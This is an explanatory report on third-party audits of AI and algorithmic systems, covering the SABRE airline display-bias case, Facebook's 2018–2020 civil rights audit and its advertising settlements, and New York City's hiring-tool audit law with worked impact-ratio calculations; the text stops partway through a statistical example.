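# Third-party audits of AI systems with required product changes: independence, scope and disclosure

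## What a third-party audit is, and what makes a product change mandatory

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body outside the company that runs the system examines whether the system or the company meets a stated criterion, then reports its finding. Companies, courts, regulators and legislatures commission such audits of social media feeds, advertising systems, hiring tools, lending models and chatbots. Sometimes the company must then change its product, but often it has no obligation to do so.

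An early case came from the airline industry. American Airlines launched a reservation system called SABRE in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using its terminals to book seats on most airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to take the first flight on the list. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the company then chose ordering criteria that matched features of its own flights, such as their connecting points, and agents began to find long and expensive American flights at the top of the screen. Rival airlines compiled data on the pattern, according to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa. In 1983 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, opened an investigation. American's president, Robert Crandall,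 told Congress that the company had built the system in order to favour its own flights. In 1984 the Board adopted rules against what it called display bias, including one that let anyone who asked learn which criteria ordered the flights and how much weight each carried. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985, and reservation systems remained regulated for some twenty years, as the US Department of Transportation later recorded.

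Metaxa counts this among the earliest AI audits, though it was a rough one. The examiners were American's competitors and had an obvious stake in the answer. The rule against display bias came after their finding, so they had no agreed standard for judging the display. They could document the bias but could not end it, which took an agency with authority over the whole industry. In a modern required audit, the rule comes first, an examiner with less at stake checks the product against it, and somebody with authority can order a repair.

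### Two traditions behind one word

Accountants audit books that the company is obliged to open to them. Social scientists also use "audit" to mean a field experiment. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared the replies. Participants do not know they are being studied, and Sandvig and colleagues point out that this breaks the ordinary rules on informed consent. Scholars have accepted the breach because the evidence is so important.

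Metaxa uses "AI audit" as social scientists do, to mean systematically probing a system's outputs from outside, typically without the company's cooperation. An audit under a court order is closer to an accountant's audit, since the order can give the auditor access to records and staff. An auditor who has the company's records can still probe the system's outputs to check those records.

### First, second and third parties

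*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of audit practice for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organisation, describes the three types of audit usually distinguished in AI policy. In a first-party audit, the company assesses its own product. In a second-party audit, the reviewer has a contract with the company. In a third-party audit, the reviewer is more independent than a second-party reviewer.

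The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses these terms differently. Its draft auditing guidelines (ISO, 2025) used "second party" for an organisation that audits its suppliers or other outside parties, and tied "third party" to the certification of management systems. The final text, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026), came out in May 2026. In the usage Bogen reports, a firm that a platform hires to examine the platform's feed is a second party, whereas ISO's second party is more like a customer inspecting a supplier's factory.

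Bogen concedes that the line between second and third parties is blurred in practice. It is simpler to call any auditor from outside the company a third party and assess its independence separately. That independence depends not only on who pays the auditor, but also on who picks the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

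### Audits and their neighbours

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" interchangeably. They are hard to distinguish by technique, since an evaluation can involve nearly the same analysis as an audit. The clearer differences are whether there is a criterion, who does the work, and what commitments follow from the conclusion.

| Activity | Criterion | Who does the work | What the conclusion commits anyone to |
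| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Yes: a rule, standard or promise | In a third-party audit, a body outside the company | A finding that the company meets the criterion or fails it; a repair only where a contract, order or law attaches one |
| Evaluation | Not always; many evaluations simply measure what a system does | Anyone, often the developer | Nothing, unless someone has tied an action to a threshold |
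| Risk assessment | Usually a list of possible harms, without a pass mark | Usually the company that builds or uses the system | The company's own priorities, unless a law adds a duty to reduce the risks |
| Certification | Yes: a published standard | A certifying body | A certificate on which buyers or regulators rely |
| Monitorship | Yes: the terms of a settlement or agreement | A monitor, over months or years | Repeated reports to the parties or the court, who may act on a breach |

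Real exercises can fit more than one of these rows. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to draw out harmful outputs, may be an open search for unforeseen harms or a check on one particular safeguard, and only the check has anything like a criterion. Bogen notes that METR, a research organisation that has developed and run model evaluations with AI companies, cautioned in 2024 that this work should not be mistaken for meaningful oversight. METR was an outside body with real access, but by its own account it was not an auditor in the full sense.

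Bogen addresses this confusion by placing each exercise on two scales. The scope of inquiry runs from exploratory (an open search for harms) through structured (a set list of harms) and focused (one harm, ideally studied by several methods) to specific (one metric or requirement). The degree of independence depends on how much control the company keeps over the systems examined, the questions asked and the findings released. A developer's own pre-launch red teaming is exploratory and has low independence. New York City's required audits of hiring tools are specific, because they measure one metric, and have medium to high independence.

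Both scales involve trade-offs. A single metric gives a clear result that can trigger action, but it misses every harm that nobody specified in advance. An open search can catch those harms, but it leaves a company plenty of room to avoid its worst problems. Journalists and academics with no tie to the company win the most trust, yet they seldom see internal data and can usually test a product only after its release. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the same survey, Bogen said the scheme drew on probably hundreds of assessment efforts. That is a broad base for classifying audits, but it doesn't show how often each type leads to a repair.

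### Why such different systems can all be audited

Feeds, advertising systems, credit models and chatbots are built very differently, but they all turn inputs into outputs that an auditor can collect, count and compare with a rule. Having the source code helps but is not always necessary.

Recommendation feeds rank posts or videos for each user, so one odd result proves nothing. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of YouTube uploaders who in 2012 tried to get their videos recommended by marking them as replies to popular news clips. Any single viewer might get such a recommendation for many reasons, and only a systematic sample could establish a pattern. Audits of advertising delivery study who sees an advertisement. After the US Department of Justice accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertisements, the two sides negotiated metrics for the delivery system, and an outside reviewer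 checks the company's reports against them.

The criterion for changing a credit model can be harder to apply because it may refer to a model that does not exist yet. The monitor of the lending company Upstart had to assess whether another model could be equally accurate with less disparate impact (a smaller gap in outcomes between protected groups). The monitor and the company reached an impasse over how the measurements should treat statistical uncertainty, according to Bogen, so they had no agreed way to answer that question.

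An auditor of a large language model also has to write the inputs. Metaxa's group built a reference set of abortion law in all fifty US states, covering procedures, weeks of pregnancy and exceptions. The group then asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude questions that real people might ask, and graded thousands of responses. Penn Engineering reports that average accuracy was about 78%, but ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was lower in states with more restrictions. Small changes in wording can shift a model's answers, so such a test needs many phrasings of each question. If the test questions were already in the training data, the score will overstate the model's accuracy.

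Output tests miss some problems in all of these fields. A system can pass a statistical test for bias and still base its decisions on stereotypes that people would reject if they could see them. Companies also update their products often, and an outsider may not notice that last month's results came from a system that is no longer running.

### Where an audit gets its force

An audit can be compulsory while the repair is optional, and the reverse happens too. It depends on who ordered what.

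**Voluntary commission.** When a company orders an audit of itself, as Facebook did with its civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020, outsiders can't compel the audit or a product change unless the company has agreed to it by contract. Bogen compares how two hiring-software companies arranged their audits. HireVue hired an audit firm and required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. Pymetrics paid university researchers through a grant before they delivered results, and gave up the right to edit or withhold their findings except to protect proprietary information. The Pymetrics terms protected the report, but Bogen describes no term in either arrangement that required the company to change its product.

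Publicity sometimes leads companies to change a product when no contract requires them to. The *Gender Shades* study measured how error rates in facial analysis varied with gender and skin tone. Its researchers had no legal power over the three large providers involved, but they credit that approach with getting all three to narrow the gaps substantially. Relying on publicity would be unwise, because research that Bogen cites found that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations.

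**Settlement or consent judgment.** The opposing party in a dispute negotiates for the audit and the product change together. An ordinary settlement is a contract, so a party that suspects a breach has to sue to enforce it. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce directly. In the 2022 housing case, Meta could propose a reviewer, the government could accept the choice or ask the court for another, and either side could take disputes to the court. The Meta judgment of August 2026 likewise pairs binding product changes with an independent auditor. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reported the judgment's entry, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that the auditor answers to a committee of state attorneys general.

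The negotiation is the weak point, because the criterion will be only as good as the parties make it, and a lawyer who isn't curious enough might settle for a promise. Metaxa recalls a lawyer who was negotiating with a large platform over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The platform had told him that nobody could reduce the bias or track any improvement. Both were possible, and Metaxa described the evaluations he should ask for.

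**A regulator's order.** A regulator can order whatever its statute allows, which may be a product change without an audit. The 1984 rules on reservation systems required the airlines to change their displays. The rules' disclosure provision gave anyone who wanted to check the means to do so, but it did not appoint an auditor.

**Statute.** A legislature can impose an audit on a whole class of companies at once, with no dispute to settle, and leave enforcement to an agency or an attorney general. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, obliges companies that use automated hiring tools to publish independent audits. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

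impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, below the 0.8 warning line generally used for US employment tests. The city's law requires this ratio to be measured and published, but it doesn't require the ratio to improve. Anyone who wants the tool changed has to use other anti-discrimination law, with the published ratio as evidence.

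The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, it must include recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out. Bogen doubts that this will reliably produce the right repairs while the law sets no concrete expectations for how a platform should deal with a given risk. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required third-party audits of the developers of very large models. It would also have given the attorney general access to the audit reports on request and the power to sue. An Illinois act has since imposed an audit requirement on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

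In the talk, Bogen describes audits and evaluations that identified a problem, but the company found the result interesting and went ahead anyway. She advises writing down, before the work starts, what will follow from each possible conclusion. This is easy for a company to do and awkward to back out of later, and it is the closest a voluntary audit can come to having the force of an order.

### The steps of an audit

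An audit with all its parts runs in this order:

1. The commissioning party, meaning whoever orders the audit, sets its scope (the systems, period, places, questions and depth) and the criterion.
2. The company, the commissioning party or a court chooses the auditor, and the terms settle who pays.
3. The company gives the auditor the data, records, systems and staff that the terms require, or the auditor tests the product from outside.
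4. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion and decides how much assurance, or confidence, the conclusion can carry.
5. The auditor reports under disclosure terms, which determine who may read, comment on, redact and publish the findings.
6. The company makes the change that an order, settlement or law requires, or answers the findings with a corrective action plan, a dated list of repairs.
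7. The auditor, a monitor or a regulator tests the changed product to find out whether the failing has gone.

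## The platform civil rights audits: what was examined and what changed

Facebook's civil rights audit ran from May 2018 to July 2020 and produced three public reports. Midway through, Facebook settled a group of discrimination lawsuits, and the settlement required it to rebuild part of its advertising system. The auditors tracked Facebook's response to both the settlement and their own recommendations, so their reports are useful for comparing how a company handles legal obligations and requests from auditors it hired.

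### How the audit began

Civil rights groups had complained to Facebook for several years. Along with some members of Congress, they pressed the company to accept an audit. Two scandals intensified the complaints. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had used fake accounts and advertisements in 2016 to stir racial hostility and discourage minority voters. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million users, most of whom had not consented.

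In May 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, whom Douek (2019) described in *Facebook Releases Civil Rights Audit Progress Report* as a highly respected advocate and a former director at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Murphy worked with a team from the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, led by partner Megan Cacace.

Murphy began by interviewing organisations about their concerns. Her first report, *Update on Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy, 2018), counted 90 organisations over about six months, while the final report put the figure for the same period at over 100. The groups were mainly worried about voter suppression, hate speech and how it was policed, discriminatory advertising, biased algorithms, privacy, the diversity of Facebook's staff, secrecy about how the company made and enforced its rules, and the lack of anyone inside it responsible for spotting civil rights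 problems before a launch. These concerns became the audit's focus areas, so Facebook's critics supplied most of the topics even though the company had picked the auditor.

Murphy measured Facebook against civil rights laws and principles in general, without a defined standard for passing. Facebook was vague about which of those laws applied to it. When Congress asked whether the Fair Housing Act covered the company, Facebook answered that it had obligations under civil rights laws like any other company. In court filings, it claimed immunity under Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Because the criterion was so loose, the auditors could raise almost any issue, and Facebook could nearly always dispute that it had failed.

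Murphy later recalled that when she started, Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and top management was not actively engaged. Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation, won a promise of a public progress report at a meeting with Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, in November 2018. The press had just revealed that Facebook had hired a communications firm to attack the credibility of civil rights groups, including Color Of Change. When the first report appeared on 18 December, Color Of Change (2018) thanked Murphy but called the report "long on excuses and short on meaningful progress", with no timeline, benchmarks or accountability mechanism. The next report set dates for many promises but, outside the advertising settlement, gave nobody a way to enforce them.

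### What the three reports covered

The December 2018 report was short and dealt mostly with that November's midterm elections. Facebook already banned false information about when and where to vote. During the audit it extended the ban to threats of violence and to false claims about how to vote, such as that people could vote through an app. It also opened a reporting channel for state election officials and let users flag incorrect voting information. Murphy listed other changes from 2018, including the removal of 5,000 advertising categories in August, but noted that many of them had developed separately from the audit. The same caution applies to all three reports, since changes made during an audit were not necessarily made because of it. Murphy left content moderation and the internal accountability structure for 2019.

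Murphy and Cacace (2019), in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, covered both, along with advertising, elections and the 2020 census. The auditors watched Facebook's content reviewers at work. An investigation also examined sample posts that reviewers had removed as hate speech and Facebook later restored because the users had been condemning hate. One cause was the reviewers' software, which sometimes failed to show a caption right next to its photo, so a reviewer could see a racist image and miss the sentence denouncing it. Facebook promised to change the display. It was also testing a process in which reviewers answered questions about a post before deciding whether to remove it, instead of deciding first and giving reasons afterwards. A year later the company reported good results and planned to use the new process for all flagged hate speech in North America, though the auditors published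 no error rates from the trial.

The audit did not cover harassment, appeals or penalties until its final phase, and a detailed check of how Facebook detected coordinated deception was outside its scope. Gizmodo (2019) reported that many civil rights leaders in talks with Facebook thought it had agreed only to half-measures.

The final report on Facebook came out on 8 July 2020 and ran to 100 pages, according to WHYY's *Facebook civil rights audit* (2020). It had chapters on accountability, elections and the census, content moderation, diversity, advertising, algorithmic bias and privacy. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp. The auditors declined to compare Facebook with its peers because they could not see how other companies operated, though they noted that Twitter had labelled a post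 by President Trump that Facebook left alone.

Some chapters are much less detailed than others. The pandemic and a run of urgent disputes took up time, so the auditors never studied harassment in the detail they had studied hate speech, and they wrote that they could not vouch for the new measures against it. The privacy chapter mainly describes Facebook's policies. The auditors had not received full details of Facebook's pilots on algorithmic bias, including the Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how accurate a model's predictions are for different groups of people. Facebook gave two examples of its fairness work: improving how a video-calling camera tracks people with different skin tones, and checking that a model for spotting political content worked equally well across India's languages and regions. The auditors could not judge how effective the programme was. They could only recommend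 that Facebook make such checks compulsory for every team that builds models.

### What the 2019 settlement made binding

Advertisers on Facebook could choose who saw their advertisements, and civil rights groups argued that this let landlords, employers and lenders exclude people by race, sex or age. The joint statement published by the ACLU (2019) lists five lawsuits and charges filed between 2016 and 2018 by civil rights groups, a labour union, workers and consumers. Facebook settled all five in March 2019. It denied wrongdoing and paid the fair housing groups $1.95 million plus $500,000 in advertising credit (Inman, *Facebook unveils new housing ad controls, settles discrimination lawsuits*, 2019).

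The main product change was a separate route for buying housing, employment and credit advertisements. It works like this:

1. The advertiser declares whether the advertisement concerns housing, a job or credit. Facebook's software looks for advertisers who fail to declare and redirects them.
2. On the restricted route, the advertiser cannot target by age, gender or ZIP code, or by interests that appear to describe a protected group. Facebook removed, for instance, interests in Spanish-language television channels and disabled parking permits.
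3. If the advertiser picks a town or an address, the target area automatically takes in everything within 15 miles, which makes it harder to trace the borders of segregated neighbourhoods.
4. Facebook cannot add a targeting term to the route without first telling the plaintiffs and giving them a chance to object.

Facebook also had to build a public search tool for housing advertisements, so that people outside the chosen audience could find them, and to have key staff trained in fair housing law. The fair housing groups' *Settlement Agreement and General Release* (2019) covers housing advertisements and disclaims any obligation between those parties on jobs or credit, unless a credit advertisement also counts as a housing advertisement. The restrictions on job and other credit advertisements come from the agreements with the other plaintiffs.

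The National Fair Housing Alliance (2019), one of the plaintiffs, announced that it would monitor the settlement and run fair housing tests on the platform. The monitoring period was three years, according to Speed Matters' *Facebook agrees to sweeping reforms to curb discriminatory ad targeting practices* (2019), a page from the Communications Workers of America, a union that was also a plaintiff.

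Facebook mostly kept to the schedule. By December 2019 the restricted route was mandatory across all its advertising tools, and the housing search tool went live on 4 December. The training was delayed, even though the commitment to provide it was binding. In June 2019 the auditors expected staff to take part within a year, but in July 2020 the expected date was early 2021.

Murphy and Cacace list the settlement first among Facebook's actions during the audit. I would not credit the audit with much of it, because Speed Matters reported more than 18 months of negotiations. The talks had therefore begun by September 2017, about eight months before Facebook hired Murphy.

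 The auditors did relay the groups' objections to Facebook and review its advertising tools while the talks went on, which may have helped.

The settlement did not require Facebook to change ad delivery, the step in which its algorithm chooses which members of an advertiser's audience see an advertisement. The company agreed only to study the potential for bias in that step. In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in both targeting and delivery. In December 2019 researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn published a study of Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found people who behaved like an advertiser's existing customers without using their age, gender or ZIP code. The results suggested that the tool could still produce biased audiences. Facebook was not bound to change delivery until the federal settlement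 of 2022.

### What Facebook volunteered

In a few places, Facebook went further than the settlement required. It promised search tools for job and credit advertisements as well as housing, and it agreed to extend the advertising changes to Canada.

The census policy was the auditors' clearest success. The auditors and civil rights groups feared that false rumours would scare immigrants and minorities away from the 2020 census, which determines how the country allocates federal money and seats in Congress. Facebook spent months drafting a policy with the auditors, the Census Bureau and outside experts, and launched it in December 2019. The policy banned everyone, including politicians, from making false statements about who could take part or claiming that taking part would bring in the police. In the first hard case, in March 2020, Facebook took more than 24 hours to decide that an advertisement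 from Trump's campaign broke the rule and should come down. The company then reviewed what had gone wrong, and later removed false claims by several public figures that only citizens could be counted.

Facebook also accepted several of the auditors' proposals on hate speech. Reviewers had been allowing hateful posts that they took for jokes, and the auditors argued that nobody could apply a humour exception consistently. Facebook replaced it with a narrower exception for satire, which it defined in detail. Its protection for national origin had covered only attacks on people from a single country, and Facebook extended it to attacks on people from a region, such as Central America or the Middle East. It also agreed to ban posts that call for harassing others, with enforcement to begin in July 2020.

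Facebook's largest voluntary promise was to hire a vice president for civil rights. It acknowledged that nobody in its senior leadership had expertise in the subject. The auditors welcomed the promise but warned that one person without a team could not review products, help write policy and advise on urgent decisions all at once.

### What the auditors asked for and did not get

In March 2019 Facebook banned praise and support for white nationalism and white separatism, but only in posts that used those terms. In June 2019 the auditors, Murphy and Cacace, asked it to extend the ban to posts that plainly promoted the ideology without naming it. A year later Facebook had not changed the rule. It pointed instead to its 350 specialists on dangerous organisations and its removal of 4.7 million pieces of content connected to organised hate in the first quarter of 2020. The auditors replied that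 they could not tell how significant that number was without knowing how much hateful content Facebook had missed.

The auditors found the same problem with user reports of voter interference. Facebook did not send most of these reports to a human reviewer and looked at them only for trends, such as many people reporting the same meme. It argued that few such reports in 2018 had concerned real violations, and that its software had found over 90% of the content Facebook removed before any user complained. The auditors pointed out that this percentage leaves out violations that nobody caught. Without a formal ruling on a post, users also had nothing to appeal, so they could not take the case to the Oversight Board, the outside panel that Facebook was setting up to review its content decisions.

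The worst dispute between Facebook and its auditors was over Trump's posts of May 2020. He called mail ballots in Nevada illegal, made a similar claim about Michigan, and wrote that California was sending ballots to anyone living in the state. Nevada and Michigan had issued their forms lawfully, and Californians had to register before they could get a ballot. Facebook's policy banned misrepresentations of voting methods, and the auditors had spent two years helping to strengthen it. Facebook left the posts up. It read the first two as accusations that officials had broken the law, which its rules allowed, and accepted that "anyone" in the third could be shorthand for registered voters. The auditors and Facebook's own voting consultant disagreed. That month Facebook also left up Trump's post about protests in Minneapolis, "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", saying its rules permitted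 warnings of government action. In all these cases, the auditors could speak directly to the decision-makers only after the decision.

Facebook would let the auditors help write a rule, but it kept the power to interpret it. It was similarly cautious about product reviews. The auditors wrote questions to help product teams spot civil rights problems, and Facebook agreed to add them to existing reviews, only one of which was mandatory. The auditors wanted Facebook to require screening of every product by people who could stop a launch.

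Under its $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, Facebook already had to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product before release, and an independent assessor reported to the regulator and a committee of the board. Its civil rights reviews were mostly optional, since the auditors could only recommend them.

### Why the criticism was severe and still not binding

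Murphy and Cacace called Facebook's recent decisions serious setbacks for civil rights and described its general approach as "too reactive and piecemeal". They were probably willing to criticise a paying client partly because Murphy's reputation depended on the groups she had interviewed, who knew what they had told her and would have noticed a whitewash. Facebook had also publicly promised the reports. By July 2020, when some civil rights groups were organising an advertising boycott, withholding the last one would have caused a scandal.

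The auditors needed hardly any inside access to write the harshest passages of the final Facebook report. These dealt with public material such as Trump's posts and Mark Zuckerberg's October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, which the auditors saw as a turning point towards a selective view of free expression. They were more restrained on questions that only internal evidence could settle, such as whether Facebook's models were fair. Their candour is good evidence that Facebook did not control their opinions, but it doesn't show that they could see everything that mattered. Both auditors also agreed to go on advising the company after the audit, and Relman Colfax was helping to develop its staff training. This gives some reason to doubt their independence, though it is hard to find a place where the final report looks softened.

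The auditors ended their final report by asking Facebook to "seriously consider, debate and make changes" on the recommendations. In *Making Progress on Civil Rights*, Sandberg (2020) accepted much of the criticism and said Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but would not make every change. She could refuse some changes because the audit was voluntary and the auditors had no contract like the plaintiffs'.

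Publicity produced some of the changes that an order would have. In June 2020, after protests by employees, members of Congress and civil rights groups, Zuckerberg left the disputed posts up but promised to review the policies on voting and state violence. On 26 June Facebook clarified that its rules banned claims that immigration agents would be at polling places, and it announced that posts about voting would carry a link to official information. The auditors had pressed for stronger voting protections for two years, so it's hard to tell how much their advice contributed and how much the uproar did.

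### What became of the commitments

Facebook continued the programme for a time after the audit ended. In January 2021 it appointed Roy Austin, a former civil rights official at the Justice Department, as its vice president for civil rights. In June 2021 it stopped presuming that politicians' posts were newsworthy. The auditors had opposed that presumption, but the immediate reason for the change was an Oversight Board ruling on the suspension of Trump's account. That November the company, by then renamed Meta, assessed its own progress in a report that counted most of the recommendations as complete or under way.

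Meta later removed some of the supporting structure. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which the auditors had hoped would catch civil rights problems in products that the screening questions did not cover. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, the monitoring tool it had given voting rights groups to find false claims about elections.

The larger reversal came on 7 January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The auditors had objected to the exemption of politicians from fact-checking, and this change extended the exemption to all US users. Meta also relaxed its hate speech rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It would keep searching automatically for grave violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe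 ones. During the audit, Facebook had cited automatic detection as a sign of progress against hate speech. The share of removed hate speech that its software found before users reported it rose from 24% in December 2017 to 65% in March 2019 and 89% in March 2020.

Three days later Meta told staff that it was ending its main diversity programmes, including its efforts to buy from minority-owned suppliers, and that it had already dropped its representation goals. In 2020 the auditors had listed Facebook's target of 30% more people of colour in leadership within five years and its plan to spend $1 billion a year with diverse suppliers as achievements, but Meta could abandon both without anyone's permission.

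The targeting limits on housing, job and credit advertisements outlasted the January 2025 changes. By then, a court was supervising the housing limits under the 2022 federal settlement. This fits the view that binding terms last longer than promises, but the advertising limits also differed from Meta's speech rules in other ways. The advertising limits affect a small part of Meta's business, and specific anti-discrimination statutes support them. The speech rules were politically disputed nationwide, and Meta changed them two weeks before a new president took office.

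### Airbnb and Google

Murphy had already led a similar review at Airbnb, the home-rental company, which hired her in 2016. Researchers at Harvard had applied the method of the CV studies to Airbnb hosts and found that they accepted guests with distinctively Black names less often. Airbnb published Murphy's report that September. It focused on whether hosts were turning guests away because of who the guests were, a much narrower question than the one at the center of Facebook's audit. In response, Airbnb required every user to accept a non-discrimination commitment and made guests' photos less prominent during booking. In 2020 it began a project with Color Of Change to measure differences in booking success by perceived race, whereas Facebook's audit had no single outcome of that kind to measure.

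Google also chose its own auditor, the law firm WilmerHale, after pressure from civil rights groups, senators and shareholders. The audit covered the company's workforce and its products, including YouTube. Google published the results in a single report in March 2023. Facebook's auditors had published two follow-up reports, from which the public learned that the company had dropped the humour exception but left the white nationalism rule unchanged.

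## Setting the scope: what is audited, and against which standard

Murphy led the civil rights audits of both Airbnb and Facebook, but the two scopes had little in common. An audit's scope sets the standard to apply, what to examine, the period and places to cover, the depth of testing, and who may later change any of these. Nobody can say what a clean result would mean until these points are settled.

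New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, is a good main case because the city made most of these choices in public and outsiders have since checked how they worked.

### Choosing the criterion

An auditor can judge a company against a law, a technical standard, the company's own policy, or a measure the auditor sets. A law has the most authority, and breaking it has consequences outside the audit. But anti-discrimination law seldom sets a numerical threshold, so the auditor has to turn a general duty into a test, which the company can dispute. Facebook's auditors, who based their focus areas on interviews with civil rights groups, repeatedly faced this problem.

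A technical standard gives every company the same checklist, which makes results comparable, but the checklist often concerns procedures. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that frontier AI developers already obtain security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2 (a scheme for checking a service provider's controls). Such a certificate shows a buyer that the company manages its security in an orderly way, but not whether its model gives dangerous answers.

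Company policies are often specific enough to check line by line, and some of the criteria in the 2026 judgment on Meta come from Meta's own policies. An audit against a policy can show whether the company kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were strong enough. A company that is free to rewrite its policy can also pass the next year's audit by weakening its commitments.

Auditors tend to set their own standard where no rule exists yet, as Metaxa's group did when it graded chatbots on abortion law. Nobody had agreed beforehand on a passing average score.

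### Model, system or organisation

The cause of a failing may lie outside the part the auditor tests. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine a regional insurer whose AI system charges more in certain parts of town. An auditor can confirm the pattern by submitting test applications. To explain it, the auditor needs the insurer's data, which date from a time when those areas had many young drivers and so more reported accidents. Farley and Lansang therefore want audits to cover the data, the model and how the company uses the model.

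They also give a real example from October 2023, when a poll generated by Microsoft appeared beside a *Guardian* article about a woman's death and asked readers to guess how she had died. A poll generator could do well in tests on fashion and sport and still produce this, because the harm came from placing a poll beside that article.

Gomez and colleagues divide what can be audited at a frontier AI developer into three levels. They were writing about internal audit, but an outside auditor has to choose among the same levels. The ratings in the last two columns of this table are their judgements, not measurements.

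| Level | What the auditor examines | What the audit can miss | How fast the finding goes stale | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model's behaviour and hidden abilities, and safeguards such as filters that block harmful output | Theft of the model, or misuse by staff | Fast, as users find new ways round the safeguards | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Dangerous abilities that the controls were not built for | Moderately fast | Medium |
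| Organisation (their "governance level") | Who approves a release, who can override a safety decision, how staff raise concerns | Technical tests that were wrong to begin with | Slowly | Low |

Combining all three kinds of audit gives the fullest picture but costs the most. If the budget allows only one, the commissioning party should choose based on the harm that worries it. If that harm is a model helping people make weapons, an organisation-level audit alone would be a poor choice, even if it is cheap and its findings stay valid for a long time.

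For a hiring tool, a model-level audit would test the scores, and a system-level audit would examine how recruiters use them. An organisation-level audit would check who can withdraw the tool after a bad result.

### What New York City chose to examine

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer or employment agency from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer or agency has posted a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rule, which has been in force since July 2023.

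The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If a tool and an interview each supply half of a candidate's mark, the tool doesn't outweigh the interview. The employer then needs no audit, even though the tool's output may determine who gets the job.

The published figures cover only people who have applied for a specific position and employees up for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, confirms that the duties don't apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a bank of CVs, contact potential candidates or invite applications. Software could pass over nearly every woman in a CV bank without affecting the figures, because those women never became applicants.

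Auditors must calculate results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can expose a tool that treats women well on average but Black women badly. The required calculations don't cover age or disability.

To set the period and places an audit covers, the rule starts from historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the research institute Data & Society, describes the law's purpose as making employers account for how their systems behave towards the actual population of job seekers. Employers may still limit the data to one region or a few months, but the department's guidance is that the audit should then explain why.

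Several employers may also share one audit based on their pooled data, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on the shared audit only if it contributed its own records. Pooling makes audits cheaper and samples larger, but it can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose two employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects 60 men and 30 women at the first, and 30 men and 60 women at the second. The pooled figures show equal selection rates, with 90 of 200 selected from each sex, although women at the first employer were half as likely as men to be selected.

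The required audit is shallow, since an auditor can do the compulsory calculations from a spreadsheet without running the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule leaves the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One contributor to the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. Conversely, a tool that picked applicants by lottery would do very well on the ratio over time, and the required calculations would not show that it was useless for finding good staff.

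For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and built software to automate compliance. They say that before copying New York, other cities should consider, among other things, the data requirements, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Their firm, Eticas, has an interest in broader audits, but the city's own published examples support several of the same concerns.

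### Working the impact ratio

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in group A, the most-selected group, and 28 of 100 in group B:

impact ratio for group B = 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

This is below the 0.8 warning threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. New York's rule uses the guidelines' calculation but does not include the 0.8 threshold.

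With samples this small, the gap might be luck. A standard way to check is to ask how often a gap this large would turn up if both groups really had the same chance:

1. Across both groups, the tool selected 68 of 200 people, or 34%.
2. If 34% were the true rate for each group, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) would be √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.067.
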